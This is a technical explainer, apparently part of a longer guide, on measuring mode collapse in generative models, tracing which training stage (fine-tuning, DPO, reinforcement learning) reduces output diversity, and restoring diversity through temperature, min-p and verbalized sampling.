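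To see how the two measures behave, suppose there are four samples, with a similarity of 1 for identical outputs and 0 for different ones. If the samples form two pairs of duplicates, two of the six distances are 0 and four are 1, so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.67. The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, which gives a Vendi score of 2.0. If three samples are identical and one is different, three distances are 0 and three are 1, so the mean distance is 0.50. The eigenvalues are ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, which gives a Vendi score of about 1.75.

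| Four samples | Different outputs | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A A A B | 2 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| A A B B | 2 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| A A B C | 3 | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| A B C D | 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Counting distinct outputs gives the same result for AAAB and AABB, while the other two measures reflect that A dominates the first set.

When every similarity is 0 or 1, the Vendi score equals the exponential of the entropy, −Σ s log s, where s is the share of each mode. If people or a language model can label the answers by mode, it is simpler to compute the entropy from those labels, without an encoder.

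When the acceptable answers are known in advance, another option is coverage, the fraction of them that appear at least once. Like the Vendi score, coverage depends on the number of samples. A fair 20-sided die shows only about 13 of its faces in 20 rolls, so a model that names 13 different numbers from 1 to 20 in 20 attempts has done about as well as uniform random sampling would.

Real similarities are rarely 0 or 1, which makes the Vendi score harder to interpret. If 16 answers express one idea in slightly different words and every pair has a similarity of 0.9, the score is 1.76, nearly two modes, even though there is only one. With 64 such answers the score rises to 2.07, so only scores from equal numbers of samples are comparable.

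Lexical measures look at wording. The simplest count distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, and Self-BLEU measures how much each output shares with the others. Long texts contain more distinct n-grams simply because they are long. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which Karouzos and colleagues used, corrects for this by dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the number one would expect if each came at random from a vocabulary of size V. For U distinct n-grams among T in total, the score is

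EAD = U / [V(1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ)].

A classifier that decides whether one text implies or contradicts another can also measure the diversity of a model's answers. The diversity score is near 0 when the answers imply each other, near 1 when they neither imply nor contradict each other, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement.

### How the measures disagree

Mean distance and the Vendi score can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model gives 16 answers in two completely different groups of eight, with identical answers within each group. Its mean distance is 0.53 and its Vendi score is 2. Another model gives 16 answers with a similarity of 0.6 between every pair. Its mean distance is lower, at 0.40, but its Vendi score is higher, at 5.35. The rankings differ because mean distance describes how far apart the answers are, while the Vendi score also reflects how many directions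 they spread in.

This happens with real answers too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on twelve topics and found that those about time were the least diverse by average similarity within each model. But by two measures of the number of directions in which the answers varied, time was the second most diverse topic and the most diverse. The answers clustered tightly around the river metaphor but differed from it slightly in many directions.

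Counting clusters is no more stable. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to 2,150 metaphors for time from the Hivemind study and got 42, 5 and 4 clusters, although 90 per cent of those answers described time as a river. For their own 750 answers they used labels instead, and the result depended on how they treated answers that offered several metaphors. Counting every metaphor gave an effective number of 6.23, while counting only the answers that settled on one gave 1.86. Evaluators therefore have to decide beforehand whether to count a list of five ideas as one output or five.

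A model's outputs can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 from the base model to two finished versions, Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the distance between sentence embeddings fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. On story writing, Think's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

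Some of that lexical rise may not come from differences between stories. EAD pools the n-grams from all 16 outputs, so a base model that repeats phrases within one rambling story also gets a low score. On one news summarisation task and on school mathematics problems, wording instead became less varied, along with meaning.

On questions about contested values, Think's embedding distance fell by 78 per cent, but the contradiction classifier still rated its answers as contradicting each other slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the model was expressing several real positions or was merely inconsistent. None of these scores identifies which views have disappeared, which matters to anyone who wants a model to represent different views.

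In mathematics, solutions can look different but use the same method. Lee and colleagues asked people with engineering backgrounds whether 80 pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Two annotators judged each pair and agreed on 80 per cent of them. Lexical and embedding distances often contradicted these judgements, for two reasons. Correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever the method, such as the restated conditions and the answer format. For the typical problem in this set, about 61 per cent of the words overlapped. Rewording also creates distance without changing the method. After small changes in notation or wording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, pairs with the same approach ended up farther apart than unaltered pairs with different approaches.

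Common metrics can detect large differences in diversity. In further tests by Lee and colleagues, the metrics usually scored a set with two approaches higher than a set with only one. They were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. They are therefore usable for detecting severe collapse but unreliable for confirming a partial repair.

A language model that sorts solutions by approach did better. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels on 85 per cent of pairs, and it contradicted the annotators on only 2 of the 64 pairs where they agreed with each other. Lee and colleagues used it to estimate the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the number was 2.30 before reinforcement learning and 1.79 after ordinary GRPO. It was lower still, at 1.52, after a variant of training that rewards differences in text.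 The text became more varied over most of that run, but 80.6 per cent of the increase came from solutions with the same approach. A score is therefore poor evidence that variety has survived if training has optimised it.

### Variety among correct outputs

A base model makes more mistakes than a tuned one, and mistakes differ from each other, so some of the measured loss of variety is the removal of errors. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from the loss of variety among correct outputs by computing the mean distance twice, once over all 16 outputs and once over the correct ones only. This works on tasks whose answers a program can check.

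If the distance falls just as much among correct outputs as among all outputs, the model has lost good answers as well as bad ones. If it falls only when wrong outputs are included, tuning has mainly removed mistakes. The share of genuine narrowing is

(fall in distance among correct outputs) / (fall in distance among all outputs).

On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the distance among all outputs fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in Think, a drop of 0.202. Among correct programs it fell from 0.196 to 0.064, a drop of 0.132, or 65 per cent of the drop among all outputs.

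The summary in the paper gives a different figure for MBPP, 38 per cent. That is close to the share left over for removed errors, so the two may have been swapped. The other summary figures also differ somewhat from those that follow from the listed distances, though the broad pattern is similar:

| Task | Genuine narrowing, as summarised | Calculated from the listed distances |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions such as length limits) | 83% | 91–95% |
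| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% | about 10% |

The ranges in the right-hand column cover the finished Think and Instruct models, except that the HumanEval figure is for Instruct only. Most of the loss on IFEval was real for both models, while almost all of the loss on HumanEval came from removing broken programs.

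A weakness of this method is that the base and tuned models' averages can cover different problems. A prompt contributes to the correct-only distance only if the model produced at least two correct outputs for it. A weak base model does this mostly on easy problems, while the tuned model also does it on hard ones. Lee and colleagues avoided this by keeping only problems on which every version of their smaller model produced at least 16 correct solutions, but the resulting test set leans towards easy problems.

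Another check is whether drawing extra samples improves accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. This comparison exaggerates the effect of lost variety, because Think was already right 93 per cent of the time and had little room to improve. Karouzos and colleagues provide a fairer comparison between two models that each solved about 49 per cent of a set of algebra problems. One was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and the other was Think with its written reasoning switched off. The first model's correct solutions differed from each other about twice as much as the second's, and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the second.

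### What the main benchmarks have found

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading language models on prompts that call for varied answers, including real user requests. The models produced much less variety than human writers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones in the same family, so high general ability does not imply varied output.

*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how the benchmark is scored. The hand-written part has 100 prompts in four categories, such as requests to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. The main score counts the groups left after merging equivalent answers among k samples, and is based on human annotations of 1,100 pairs of answers. The quality score is based on a hypothetical user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p. Such a user reaches the tenth answer with probability p⁹, which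 is 13 per cent when p is 0.8, so variety that appears only after many attempts adds little to the score.

For the Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues filtered real conversations with chatbots to obtain 26,070 open-ended requests, then had 25 models each answer 100 of them 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection had an average similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

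The random pairs are a poor standard because answers to unrelated requests share no topic. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same question in the same format, but not all of it, since pairs in that study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The revised Hivemind paper acknowledges that random pairs only indicate the scale.

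Neither paper measured how similar people's answers to those requests would be. The Hivemind figures are good evidence that models repeat themselves more than the range of possible ideas requires, but they do not establish that models repeat themselves more than people do. *NoveltyBench* provides more direct evidence for that second claim by comparing models with human writers.

For images, Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, with 3,200 prompts divided equally among faces, art styles, layouts and tones. Its measures differ by category:

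- For faces, a face-recognition network measures the average similarity between the people in different pictures.
- For styles, the method finds the closest real painting to each generated picture and estimates how much of a painting collection such matches would reach. It divides the result by the same estimate for real paintings.
- For layouts, a detector draws boxes around the objects, and the score is 1 minus the average overlap between boxes in different pictures.
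- For tones, the score adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

Chen and colleagues compared FLUX.1 Dev, an image generator with public weights, with versions tuned to the HPS-v2.1 reward model by Flow-GRPO and by DanceGRPO, a similar method:

| Measure | FLUX | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 reward | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
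| Coverage of styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Variety of tones | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

As the reward rose, every measure of variety got worse. Twenty human evaluators also noticed the loss when they chose among five models based on how well each produced the variety that the prompts requested. For tone, they chose FLUX 26.7 per cent of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7 per cent.

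Measuring only the variety of faces could still have missed the problem. When Chen and colleagues added a second reward for matching the prompt, DanceGRPO's faces (0.252) became slightly more varied than FLUX's, but its style coverage fell to 0.108.

Only the layout score compares pictures made from the same prompt. The other three use prompts that specify different faces, styles or tones, so they test whether the generator can follow those instructions. The layout score and the pairwise distances of Kang and colleagues are therefore the suitable measures for detecting collapse within a prompt.

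### What else can change the scores

Temperature affects variety, and recommended values often differ between models. Karouzos and colleagues tested the Olmo base model at its recommended settings (temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7) and at the settings used for all models. The shared settings lowered the average embedding distance by 11 per cent and the lexical score by 18 per cent. These changes were small compared with the loss from tuning, but they varied by task: the distance fell by about a third on MBPP and rose by 10 per cent on one set of news articles. Using the same settings for every model isolates the effect of training. Testing each model at its recommended settings is also useful because it measures the variety users get.

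Guidance strength has a similar effect on images, so if the tuned model runs at a higher strength than the base model, an evaluator should also run the base model at that strength.

Length is harder to rule out. Karouzos and colleagues found no consistent relation between a task's average answer length and its diversity. For example, two tasks with answers of about 140 words had average distances of 0.13 and 0.26. But this compares tasks, whereas detecting collapse means comparing the base and tuned models on the same prompt, where their answers may differ in length. Cutting both models' answers to the same length is a simple test. Long answers are also a problem because the encoder used for most of these measurements, all-mpnet-base-v2, by default ignores everything after the first 384 word pieces. Two 700-word stories with the same opening and different endings would therefore look nearly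 identical.

Different encoders put similarity on different scales, so the 0.8 threshold from the Hivemind study can't be applied to another encoder. Encoders also capture different features. For correct MBPP programs, Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the code as well as its embeddings. The structural scores averaged 0.93 for the base model and 0.59 for Think, where 1 means that two programs share no structure. A ranking that holds under two quite different encoders is more credible than one that depends on a single encoder.

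Broken outputs are probably the most misleading, because most measures count them as diverse. On HumanEval, the Olmo base model's mean distance was 0.411 over all outputs but 0.123 over correct ones. The layout score in DivGenBench has the same problem, because it divides the overlap between two pictures by the larger number of detected objects. If a prompt asks for three boats and the generator draws two in one picture and five in another, the similarity cannot exceed 0.4, and the error counts as variety. A model can therefore appear to recover from collapse when it has only started to fail more often. To guard against this, evaluators can remove failed outputs before measuring distances and report how many they removed.

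## Finding the training stage at which diversity was lost

Most tuned language models go through several stages of training, any of which may narrow the output. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model to imitate example answers, and continue with DPO, reinforcement learning or both. Comparing the base model with the finished one measures the total loss of diversity but does not show which stage caused it. Whether the model needs new data, a new objective or a repaired adapter depends on which stage was responsible.

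### Comparing saved checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights from some point in training. To find where diversity fell, an evaluator runs the same test on the base model and on the checkpoint from the end of each stage. If D is the mean pairwise distance between outputs, the share of the base model's diversity that a stage removed is

(D before the stage − D after the stage) / D of the base model.

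For example, when the Instruct version of Olmo 3 summarises news articles from the XSum collection, D is 0.451 for the base model, 0.282 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.083 after DPO and 0.081 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity, DPO 44 per cent and reinforcement learning less than 1 per cent.

These shares add up to the total loss, but they understate the effect of later stages, which have less diversity left to remove. Dividing each stage's drop in distance by the distance at the start of that stage corrects for this. By that measure, DPO removed 71 per cent of the diversity that remained after supervised fine-tuning.

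Checkpoints from within a stage can also show when diversity was lost. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by reinforcement learning for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, its single-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was right fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Stopping at epoch 5 would have given nearly all the accuracy and avoided the later loss. A comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would miss this and suggest that higher accuracy had required giving up some variety.

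If diversity fell during supervised fine-tuning, the example answers are the first thing to examine and probably need replacing. Strengthening the KL penalty in a later stage is unlikely to help, because it pulls the model towards a reference model that is usually the fine-tuned copy, which has already lost diversity. If diversity fell only during preference tuning, developers can return to the last checkpoint with varied outputs and change the reward, the penalty or the length of the run.

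When preference tuning was done through an adapter, sampling with the adapter switched off is a quick check. If the outputs become varied again, the adapter is responsible, and repairing it may be enough. If they stay narrow, an earlier stage has changed the underlying weights, and weakening the adapter will not restore variety.

### Three training lines from one base model

The most detailed comparison of this kind is the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, with 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, 15 tasks and 16 samples per prompt. The tasks covered summarisation, programming, mathematics, factual questions, general instructions, stories and contested values. The checkpoints belong to three training lines:

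- Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers that two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written. It then went through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning.
- Instruct went through the same three stages with different data. Its 2.2 million examples came from a wider set of sources, including several GPT models, and contained no written reasoning. Its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs.
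- RL-Zero consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different kinds of reward.

The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
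| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct used the same sequence of methods and ended up almost equally narrow, but they lost their diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to the data. Two teacher models write similar answers, so a model that imitates them narrows immediately. By the time DPO begins, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model already produces, so DPO has little variety left to suppress.

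This is plausible, but Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the number of teachers alone. DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity remaining in Think and more than a third of that remaining in Instruct, so Think's lower diversity before DPO does not fully explain its smaller drop. Either the narrow starting point also weakened the updates, or the different preference pairs mattered.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Instruct lost 73 per cent of the base diversity at supervised fine-tuning and 4 per cent at DPO. On CRUXEval, which asks the model to predict what a program will do, it lost 9 per cent at supervised fine-tuning and 63 per cent at DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased the distance from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078. An evaluator who tested only one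 of these tasks could blame supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning, depending on the task.

Supervised fine-tuning for the Instruct line started from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62 per cent of its diversity, not from the base model. The 38 per cent loss in the table is therefore what remained after a partial recovery. Retraining on the Instruct data restored 40 per cent of the lost diversity on the median task. Based on the listed distances, results ranged from an 89 per cent recovery on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, to a further loss on two tasks.

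Some of the recovered variety was among good answers. The mean distance between correct solutions to algebra problems was 0.119 in the base model, 0.051 after the Think fine-tuning and 0.110 after the Instruct fine-tuning. But accuracy fell from 76 per cent at the Think checkpoint to 56 per cent at the Instruct checkpoint. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, an automatic judge preferred the Think checkpoint's summary to the reference 97 per cent of the time, and the Instruct checkpoint's 20 per cent of the time. DPO then lowered the distance between correct algebra solutions to 0.067 without raising accuracy. Broader examples can thus restore diversity to a collapsed model, but a later stage may reduce it again, so a developer who replaces the examples also has to check the later stages.

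The 93 per cent figure for RL-Zero is only limited evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm, because most of these models had learned little. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50 and 61 per cent, compared with 56 for the base model and 93 for Think. One variant with longer training on code improved from 2 to 67 per cent on HumanEval. The distance among all its outputs stayed slightly above the base model's, but the distance among correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071. The comparison among correct programs is rough, since the base model solved few of the problems. The 93 per cent is also an average over six models, three of which kept only about half the base diversity on general instructions.

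A more important limitation for preference tuning is that the study cannot isolate how much diversity a model loses when developers optimise it against a learned preference score. DPO was the only stage that trained on preferences, and it used no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct lines used no KL penalty and relied on verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. These rewards lack the typicality and style biases of a learned score.

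### Removing the written reasoning

Only Think writes out its reasoning, so its response format could have caused some of its difference from Instruct. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, which made the Think checkpoints answer immediately. If the written reasoning had caused every attempt to reach the same answer, removing it should have made the answers more varied.

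They concluded that removing the reasoning recovered no diversity at any stage. The distances support this for most tasks. Averaged over the 12 tasks other than summarisation, the finished Think model's distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. On algebra, removing the reasoning lowered accuracy from 77 to 49 per cent but barely changed the distance, which went from 0.062 to 0.064.

Summarisation is an exception that the paper's conclusion passes over:

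| Summaries of | Distance with reasoning | Distance without | Preferred to reference, with | Preferred to reference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| News (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| News (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

On Reddit posts, the distance returned almost to the base model's 0.353, but the summaries became worse than the base model's. Much of the added variety may therefore come from poor summaries. No program can pick out the correct summaries, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the added variety was useful.

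The test makes it unlikely that writing out the reasoning causes the collapse on most tasks, and it supports the view that training has changed the distribution in the weights. Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that no change at inference time can solve the problem by itself. One intervention, in a format that Think had not been trained to use, is too little evidence for that, and a different prompt might still recover variety. The test also scored only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning varies between attempts that reach the same answer.

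### Why earlier work blamed other stages

The disagreement over which training stage reduces diversity began with a mistake about how one model was trained. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a Conjecture post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave far more confident and repetitive outputs than its base model, davinci. In the post's original title, Janus attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model against a learned reward model. Janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002 and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*.

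OpenAI had instead trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post by other researchers, compared the models and found more collapse in the supervised one.

That comparison did not rule out RLHF as the cause either. A commenter on Janus's correction reported that Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had said the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on their outputs might only have copied their narrowness. The Olmo result has the same problem. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, had gone through reinforcement learning, which may partly account for the 62 per cent loss at supervised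 fine-tuning.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made a more controlled comparison and found that RLHF caused a large loss of diversity. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The version tuned by PPO against a learned reward model varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised version it started from. A classifier for contradiction and agreement between summaries showed no meaningful difference. They also saw no clear difference on general instructions, and suspected this was because their metrics suited short outputs.

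Kirk and colleagues also tested a control called best-of-16, which samples 16 outputs from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. Across different posts, its summaries were about as varied as the supervised model's or more so, whereas the PPO model's were slightly less varied. Selecting for high reward alone therefore does not explain the similarity across prompts, which suggests that the cause is how PPO optimises the reward. Raising the KL penalty lowered quality, as expected, but it also lowered within-prompt diversity. According to the formula for the optimum, a higher penalty should move the model back towards the supervised model, so these runs may not have been near their optimum.

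Kirk's result differs from the Olmo result mainly because Kirk and colleagues measured losses from the supervised model, so they could not detect anything lost before it. The same comparison on Olmo's Think line would show no net loss, because diversity was 38 per cent of the base level both after supervised fine-tuning and at the end of training. In the Instruct line it would show a fall from 62 to 34 per cent. The supervised data also differed, since Kirk's model learned from summaries that many people had written for about 120,000 Reddit posts, while Think learned from the output of two models.

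In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured diversity at each step of a controlled pipeline and found that the stage at which it was lost depends on the kind of diversity. The supervised and reward-based steps had different effects on the spread of the model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its complete outputs. These measures can diverge. For example, a model that chooses freely among ten opening words but continues each one in a fixed way has low average uncertainty per token, yet it can still write ten different answers. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* relied on the models' confidence in their predictions, while the Olmo figures compare finished answers, so the two results need not agree on which stage reduced diversity more.

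*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern close to Think's on reasoning tasks. During supervised fine-tuning, single-attempt accuracy improved but the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts fell, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

### Separating the data from the method

To separate the effect of the data from that of the method, researchers have to start from the same model and change one of them at a time. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) came close to this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by giving different methods the same one-sided goal. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of a model to favour one side and tested checkpoints throughout each run.

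Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made the chosen side dominate the model's default answers, even on topics absent from training. Under supervised fine-tuning, this happened on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. A one-sided training signal can cause collapse through any of these methods. Because the experiment used an extreme signal and only two options per question in training, it does not show which method would narrow a model most on ordinary data.

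There is also some evidence that data affects diversity when the method is held fixed. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from diverse sources reduced the collapse of a model's output distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency towards collapse and can bring diversity closer to the target whether it starts too low or too high. Both results favour the explanation that Karouzos and colleagues gave for Think, and make new training examples a reasonable remedy when diversity is lost during supervised fine-tuning.

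Dierking and colleagues' early checkpoints still took the side opposite their default when the prompt asked for it. Later checkpoints increasingly failed to do this, and in most of those cases they also failed to recognise which answer matched the request. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the ability to switch sides while mostly preserving the one-sided default. An evaluator should therefore test each checkpoint with both a neutral prompt and an explicit request for an alternative. Two checkpoints with equally narrow defaults may need different repairs if only one can still produce the alternative on request.

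## Restoring diversity without further training

The remedies for mode collapse that need the least computing change only the sampling settings or the prompt. They can work only if the lost modes are suppressed, meaning that the tuned weights can still generate them. Putting some of the base model's weights back into the tuned model takes slightly more computing, from minutes to hours, but no training data. It could also recover modes that tuning had erased.

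### Temperature and min-p

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. The obvious first step is to raise the temperature. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose that a tuned model starts a joke with one favourite word 98 per cent of the time. Nine other good openings have a probability of 0.2 per cent each, and 20,000 unsuitable tokens share the last 0.2 per cent equally. Raising the temperature has the following effect:

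| Temperature | Favourite opening | Nine other good openings | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| 2.0 | 13% | 5% | 82% |

Raising the sampling temperature at first gives good alternatives more probability, but unsuitable tokens gain much more in total because there are so many of them. The same problem appears in the formula for the training optimum, q*. If one could apply a temperature T to whole outputs, q* would become proportional to p(y)^(1/T) × exp(R(y)/(βT)). The reward gaps would shrink as if β were T times larger, but the differences between base probabilities would shrink too, so nonsense that the base model had made rare would become more likely.

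*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data. At that setting, its text was less like the training data and less plausible according to a separate language model. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) measured recall, the share of the target distribution that a model covers. As temperature increased, recall typically rose to a peak and then fell. The paper recommends training for high recall first, then lowering the temperature to gain precision.

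Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures safe by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. In the joke example at temperature 1.5, a fraction of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 6.3 per cent. Each of the nine good alternatives has only about 1 per cent, so min-p removes them along with the unsuitable tokens, and the model always picks the favourite opening. A fraction of 0.01 would keep the alternatives and give them a combined probability of 13 per cent. At temperature 3, the alternatives would survive even a fraction of 0.1, but only if the software applies the temperature before the cutoff.

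A well-placed cutoff works in this example because every good opening is more probable than every unsuitable one. To test whether real models rank tokens this way, Banayeeanzade and colleagues made Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue a story from many next tokens, and a language model judged whether each result was valid. Valid tokens appeared far down the ranking, mixed with invalid ones, so any cutoff either lost good continuations or let in bad ones. These losses compound over a text. If a cutoff strict enough to exclude every bad continuation also discards a fifth of the good ones at each of ten points, only 11 per cent of the good outputs remain reachable.

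Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's token ranking was better on a simpler task, naming a random US state. Keeping exactly as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones gave perfect validity and diversity. Standard cutoff rules did worse because they do not determine that number.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reported that min-p gave better and more varied creative writing than top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the human ratings and found that the original paper had left out the third of them that covered ordinary temperature sampling. Of their 12 tests comparing min-p with ordinary sampling and top-p, only one showed an advantage for min-p after correction for multiple testing. In that test, min-p scored higher on quality than ordinary sampling at temperature 3, where removing unlikely tokens should help most. Min-p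 is a reasonable safeguard at high temperatures, but there is little evidence that it repairs collapse.

### Verbalized sampling

Changing the prompt can do more. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of collapse, also developed verbalized sampling, in which the model writes several answers and states a probability for each. A suitable prompt would be:

> Write five different openings for a short story about a bear. After each one, give its probability as a number between 0 and 1. Draw on the full range of possible openings, including unusual ones.

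The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask for k answers with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used five for creative writing, because quality fell when they asked for too many at once.
2. Separate the answers and rescale the stated probabilities to sum to 1.
3. Draw one answer, either in proportion to these probabilities or with equal chances.
4. Repeat the request if more answers are needed. Thirty answers take six calls, and an application that can use all of them can skip the draw.

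Suppose a model tells the mugged coffee joke nine times in ten when asked for a coffee joke. Asked for five, it might give that one a probability of 0.35 and the others 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Even if it returned the same list every time, drawing from the list with these probabilities would produce the mugged coffee joke only about a third of the time. The entropy of these probabilities corresponds to an effective number of 4.4 jokes. But a fixed list can't provide more than five jokes, so variety between lists still matters.

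Zhang and colleagues argue that this effect occurs because different prompts collapse to different modes. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, but a request for a distribution of jokes typically gets a varied list. They prove that such a list could reproduce the base model's distribution exactly if it covered every output and stated the right probabilities. The proof does not show that a real model will do this, because the model generates the stated probabilities as text and may get them wrong.

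In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the names of US states. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to the frequencies of those names in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased diversity in meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from asking for one answer. People also noticed the difference when they rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

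| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list achieved 93 per cent of the improvement for jokes but only 6 per cent for stories. A user who wants varied jokes can therefore ask for several, while stories seem to need the prompt that also asks for probabilities.

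The added variety also helped when the outputs were used as training data. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Without these questions, the models' average accuracy was 32.8 per cent. It fell to 30.6 per cent with questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3 per cent with questions from plain lists and 36.1 per cent with questions from verbalized sampling.

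More capable models benefited more. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The basic method also lowered quality, mainly in the smaller models. Asking the model to think step by step first, or to produce further batches in the same conversation, avoided this loss and improved quality in the larger models.

A large model may gain more from a better prompt than a small one and still end up further below its base model in diversity. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tested two related prompts for stories, one that asked for ideas first and one that asked for several stories in one reply. With both, the tuned models remained much less diverse than their base models, and larger tuned models were generally less diverse than smaller ones.

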